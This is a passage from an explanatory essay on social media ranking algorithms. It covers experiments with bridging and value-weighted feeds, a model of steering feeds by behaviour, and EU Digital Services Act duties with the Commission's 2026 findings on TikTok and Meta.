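Taken together, the rankers lowered affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees out of 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with a shift of about two degrees when other researchers moved hostile posts down X's feed. That shift was entirely in warmth towards the other party, whereas part of the narrowing here came from people cooling towards their own.

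The result is encouraging but not conclusive. It passed the usual 5% threshold, but it was one of ten main outcomes. If none of the rankers had any effect and the outcomes were independent, ten such tests would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation. This adds some support, but less than five separate experiments would, because all the rankers shared one control group. A permanent change could also have a larger effect. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones, and writers had no reason to adapt to the new rankings.

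"Diverse Approval" comes closest to bridging in the strict sense, since it selected posts by expected approval from both parties. In the first two rankers, "bridging" refers to qualities of the text. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence for moving constructive posts up and outrage down than for ranking posts by agreement between the parties.

Users' reports of good experiences on the platforms fell slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of "Add News" and "Challenging Stereotypes". The ranker that also ranked toxic posts lower reduced polarisation without a significant fall in good experiences. None of the rankers detectably improved people's knowledge of the news, even the one that added news.

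The effect on engagement was also small, and it differed by platform. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Since an outsider's reordering raised time on X, X's own ranking was not the best possible one for holding desktop users. X may have been optimizing for something else, or it may have tried to maximize time and failed, and the increase alone can't show which.

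### Letting users weight values

All five of those rankers pursued aims that researchers had chosen. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* instead lets each user decide. It uses the same 19 values as the study of X's feed by some of the same researchers. GPT-4o reads a post's text, images and links and scores how strongly the post supports each value, from 0 (not at all) to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the feed sorts posts by

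score = Σ weight × value label.

Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5. A post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for wealth gets 4 − 1 = 3 points. Predicted engagement is not part of the score and affects the ranking only when posts tie, because tied posts keep their original order.

The model's labels were about as reliable as a person's. On 4,562 posts that at least four people had rated, the model's ratings were 0.95 points from the average human rating, while an individual rater's were 1.07 points from the average of the others.

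The researchers then tested whether people could recognise the result. In the first experiment, 141 X users filled in a questionnaire about their values. Each then compared two versions of their own For You feed, one in X's order and one sorted by a value they held strongly, and said which contained more of that value. They were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised caring 90% of the time, but were right only 47% of the time when the value was avoiding upsetting other people, which is no better than chance.

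In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Some could move only one, others up to five, and one group all 19. People who moved one slider later picked out their own feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who moved more than one. Beyond that, moving more sliders made little difference. Some people with all 19 sliders complained that there were too many options.

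For the 47 people who could move every slider, the researchers compared the new order of posts with X's, using a measure called Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of posts and checks whether both rankings put the same one first:

τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order.

Identical rankings score 1, exactly reversed ones score −1, and unrelated ones score about 0. The average was 0.06, meaning about 53% of pairs were in the same order and 47% were reversed. Knowing X's order barely helped predict the order that a person's chosen values would produce. Scores for individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

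The researchers conclude that current ranking does not reflect the values users want to see. The tau alone is too weak to support this conclusion, since sorting the posts alphabetically would also score about 0. It also compares only posts that X had already selected for the For You feed. The direction of the changes is better evidence. X's order gave the most prominence to pleasure and novelty. The users' settings added over three times as much emphasis to values such as caring and tolerance as to success, power and wealth. But the experiments lasted one session and tested whether people recognised their feeds, not whether they would choose to keep using them.

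The formula also has a side effect that the sliders don't show. All 19 values became more prominent on average, including those that few people had asked for. A joke that expresses none of the values scores zero, so any post with a positive score ranks above it. A feed built this way can therefore favour earnest posts in general. That preference would be an implicit objective, even though the system was designed to make objectives explicit.

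A more familiar worry is echo chambers. Someone who raises tradition and lowers tolerance may stop seeing the case for tolerance. Reordering Twitter feeds by stated preferences left people with fewer posts from the other political side, so the worry is reasonable. The researchers suggest, but did not test, limiting how far one user can push a value away from what the rest of the population sees, or mixing in posts that express other values but still have broad appeal.

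### Steering a feed by behaviour

Users can try to change a feed without new controls by ignoring what they don't want to see more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses when this is worthwhile. It builds on a model by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a user has a reflective and an impulsive side. In Shirali's version, the reflective side decides whether to open an item, and the impulsive side decides how long to stay. The feed learns from what the user opens and selects items to maximise her total viewing time.

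Suppose a man who opens a tempting video watches it for ten minutes on average, and a more rewarding one for four. If he opens everything, the feed gets more watch time by showing him tempting videos. Rewarding videos get more only if he keeps opening them all and opens fewer than 40% of the tempting ones, since at 40% both kinds average four minutes (0.4 × 10 = 4). Each time he refuses a video, he misses whatever he would have enjoyed in it, and the feed may take a while to distinguish him from the many people who want the tempting videos.

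How far ahead he looks therefore matters. In a simplified case, a tempting video is worth 1 point to him, a rewarding one is worth 3, and he has to refuse ten tempting videos before the feed changes. He gives up 10 points, then gains 2 more per video than he would have from tempting ones, so he breaks even after 15 videos, including the ten he refused. If he thinks only five videos ahead, he will never start refusing. Shirali shows that each type of user has such a critical horizon, and that users who don't look that far ahead end up serving the feed's objective.

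A small effort that the feed can observe, such as an extra click, can shorten the horizon considerably because it lets people signal disapproval without refusing the video. If a button changed the feed's recommendations after two videos, the man in the example would break even after three at most. This theoretical result assumes that the feed interprets its users correctly. A real button helps only if the ranker gives it enough weight.

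### Who chooses the weights

Most platforms at the workshop said only a few percent of their users touch any ranking control apart from following accounts. Putting a control on every post or prompting people to use it can raise participation, and one platform raised it as much as tenfold. Controls can be informative even when few people use them. In 2022 Facebook used clicks on the X in the corner of a post to predict what people would dislike. Adding that prediction to the ranking cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10% and raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3%. But people can abuse such signals, for example by coordinating to report posts so that they rank lower for everyone.

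Default settings strongly affect which options people end up using. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to switch the option on, and 35% left them hidden when that was the default. If a platform offered 19 value sliders, the starting positions chosen by the company would probably affect feeds more than users' adjustments would.

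Someone has to choose what a feed pursues, and a designer who chooses "less polarisation" is making a political judgment, because some conflicts deserve strong feelings. A designer who optimises for engagement is making a judgment just as much, since giving replies a weight of 5 in the ranking is also a choice. A stated aim such as "raise posts that both parties value" at least gives critics something definite to dispute.

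### What EU law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommenders. Platforms must name the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have to change those parameters.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including risks to elections, public debate, children and people's mental well-being. They must take reasonable and effective measures against those risks, which can include changing the recommender. They must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests.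 That version could show posts in chronological order or show everyone the most popular posts.

Meta's American settlement covers teenagers, but in the EU adults also have a right to this option. It will probably have a limited effect if people have to find it themselves. Research at Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of its ranked feed. Platforms have little reason to encourage more people to opt out, because a group that Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

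### The Commission's findings on TikTok and Meta

In 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, issued three preliminary findings about addictive or harmful feeds. The companies can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. If it confirms the findings, it can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

The first, in February, concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and TikTok's "highly personalised recommender system", according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). The Commission thought TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night, and that its time-management tools were too easy to dismiss. It wanted TikTok to change the basic design, including the recommender. TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings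 were "categorically false and entirely meritless".

In July the Commission reached similar conclusions about Facebook and Instagram. It sought several changes, including making recommendations less engagement-driven (Erkul Dayanç, 2026, *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act*). A Meta spokesman disagreed, saying the Commission had not properly considered the company's steps to protect teenagers, such as the special accounts Instagram introduced for them in 2024 (Radio Svoboda, *Єврокомісія попередньо встановила, що соцмережі Meta «викликають звикання» й порушують закони ЄС*).

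The finding of 6 November deals most directly with how the feed ranks videos. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them. The Commission thinks TikTok gives viewing time more weight than users' express requests to see less of something, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*. Its suggested remedies include relying more on explicit preferences and no longer using viewing time as a signal. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reported that TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see.

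If the Commission is right about the weights, TikTok's "not interested" button is a weak version of the signal in Shirali's model. If a girl presses it but lingers on the next video about dieting, the feed would respond mainly to the lingering.

Removing viewing time from TikTok's formula would probably help her, but it could create another problem. The leaked formula also rewards likes and comments, which would then make up more of the score. At Facebook and X, the weight on comments and replies seemed to favour provocation. TikTok's feed could become less absorbing but more quarrelsome unless the company also gave explicit preferences enough weight to compensate.

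### Whether disclosure can reveal an implicit objective

Users can learn from a statement of main parameters that a feed is ranked partly by how likely they are to comment, but they can't learn which posts people comment on, either from the statement or from the weights that X has published.

The duty to give reasons for the parameters' relative importance could be more revealing. If a platform had to explain that replies count for ten times as much as likes because users in its tests stayed longest at that setting, readers would learn the launch objective, which the formula leaves out. But a company could instead write that replies are a strong sign of relevance, which would be true and give readers almost no information.

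Risk assessments suit implicit objectives better because they start from what the feed does to people rather than what its designers wrote. Their weakness is that each platform assesses itself. The Commission can check these assessments against evidence the public never sees, and it used TikTok's internal data and documents for its February finding. Records of launch decisions would be particularly useful for these checks, as they would be for judging Instagram's milestones.

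The unprofiled feed also gives outside auditors a baseline. One audit of TikTok compared an account's feed with what the account saw before TikTok learned its interests. Auditors in the EU could instead run the profiled and unprofiled versions side by side to see how personal data changes the feed. But if the unprofiled version ranks videos by popularity, the comparison won't show how engagement has already affected which videos are popular.
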